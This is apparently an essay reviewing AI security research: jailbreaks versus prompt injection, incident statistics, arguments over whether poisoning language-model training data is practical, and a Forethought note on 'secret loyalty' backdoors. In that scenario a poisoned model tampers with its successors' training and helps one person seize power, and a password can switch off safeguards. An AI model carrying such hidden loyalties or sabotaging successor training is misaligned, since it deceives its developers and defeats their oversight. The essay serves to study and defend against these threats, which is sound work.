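Researchers may have studied inputs most because attacks on them warrant the most attention. An attacker only has to type to attempt a jailbreak, or send an email to attempt an injection. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, many more respondents had systems open to hostile inputs than had training data an outsider could alter. Agents increase the potential harm, since an injected instruction can now cause them to move files or publish software.

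Iyer and colleagues found almost four times as many papers with jailbreaks as with prompt injection. If the reasoning above had guided research, prompt injection should have received more attention, because it harms people other than the attacker. Researchers should also have studied retrieval early, since anyone can publish a web page. The reasoning clearly fits only the recent move towards attacks that take over a system or its tools, which became more common as agents did.

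A defender of the jailbreak papers could reply that counting only victims inside the conversation misses the worst cases. If a jailbroken model helped someone make a biological weapon, the victims would be members of the public, and OpenAI's $50,000 reward suggests that at least one developer takes this risk seriously. This is a good reason to study jailbreaks that extract dangerous knowledge, but not those that produce rude language.

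Research doesn't closely follow recorded harm either. Piao and colleagues looked at about 320 incidents involving the companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26 per cent, system failures and limitations for 25 per cent, and misinformation for 15 per cent. Academic security papers dealt mainly with technical attacks. However, the incident database relies heavily on news reports, and successful poisoning is so hard to detect that it would rarely appear in these figures.

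### The case that poisoning is impractical

He and colleagues give the fullest argument that poisoning a real language model is harder than the literature suggests. The attacker first has to get text into the data. Companies keep their datasets private, and before training on web pages, a developer such as Meta removes unsafe material, extracts the useful text and discards low-quality pages. The developer also supervises the people who write and rate examples for later training. Companies that fine-tune a model usually have datasets small enough to inspect carefully. Document collections for RAG are often internal, with controls on who can add to them.

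Even if poisoned data gets into training, the attacker has no control over what happens to it afterwards. Instruction tuning, training on human preferences and a customer's own fine-tuning each use different data and a different method, and any of them can overwrite what the model learned before. Examples in a user's prompt can also weaken the effect of poison introduced during instruction tuning, according to a 2024 study that He and colleagues cite. An experiment that poisons one stage and tests the model immediately afterwards omits most of these obstacles.

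The argument about access is strong for private data such as hospital files, because the hospital can control who adds records. It is weak for the public web, where developers don't control who writes on the pages they crawl. Some of the comments planted by Graf et al. got through a real pipeline's filters, and the wiki attack described by Carlini et al. requires only an ordinary user account. He et al. themselves cite Carlini et al. as an example of a practical attack.

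Training data also has to be cleaned far more thoroughly if a few hundred documents are enough for an attack. Souly and colleagues published that result eight months after He and colleagues made their argument.

The point about later training has held up better, since clean training weakened many, though not all, of the backdoors in later experiments. No public experiment has followed a few hundred planted web pages through a commercial developer's entire process to a finished product, so the evidence doesn't yet support confident claims in either direction.

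He and colleagues complain that plenty of poisoning research is of the wrong kind, not that such research is scarce. They want experiments in which the attacker controls one early stage and has to produce an effect in the final model. They also suggest that developers use poisoning methods themselves, for example to mark a model so they can recognise a stolen copy, or to find which training examples cause a bias.

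### The case for preparing early

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, focuses less on strangers who post on web pages than on a foreign intelligence service, a company's own employee, or an AI system with aims of its own. Private datasets and supervised annotators give little protection against an attacker who already has access to them.

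The outcome it fears most is a "secret loyalty", in which a model covertly works for a particular person. The argument runs as follows:

1. An AI company comes to rely on its models for nearly all of its research on new models.
2. An attacker poisons the training of one such model so that it is secretly loyal.
3. That model tampers with the training of its successors, which become loyal to the same person.
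4. Eventually all the company's most capable systems share the loyalty, and they help that person to seize power.

The loyalty might be active all the time or only after someone enters a password. In a milder version, the password just switches off the model's safeguards, and an insider then uses the model to help poison later models. Forethought thinks this version is less worrying but may be much harder to defend against.

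It accepted in January 2026 that models were not capable enough for such an attack to be catastrophic. It argued for starting early mainly because good defences take many rounds of attack and repair to develop. Experiments would also help predict when the danger will become real, and would show companies which security measures to begin building. A tamper-proof record of everything a model was trained on, for instance, could take a long time to set up.

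The proposed research is a contest between a red team, which poisons a model, and a blue team, which tries to detect the poisoning. In one version the blue team can inspect a complete record of the training data, and in another it can examine only the trained model. Forethought would put about 40 per cent of additional effort into the first version and about 55 per cent into the second, because companies may not have a complete record if very capable AI arrives soon.

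The weak point is that every step in a long chain has to succeed without anyone noticing, and Forethought gives no probability for any of them. Forethought would presumably reply that the result could be irreversible, so even a small chance justifies some work. That is reasonable, but it supports a modest research programme more clearly than a large shift away from prompt injection, which is already causing damage.

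He et al. would disagree with Forethought less than it might seem. Their doubts concern attackers who lack access to the training process and lose control of the poisoned data after planting it, while the insider Forethought describes may have access throughout training. Both also want tests that track the effects of poisoned data through to the model people use.

Such an insider may not need to poison the model. Forethought suspects that leading companies can't yet reliably prevent someone from replacing a widely used model with an altered one. If so, swapping the model is probably easier than poisoning it, and no method for finding poisoned data would help. Forethought therefore gives this situation only about 5 per cent of the agenda's research effort and treats it as a matter for ordinary information security.
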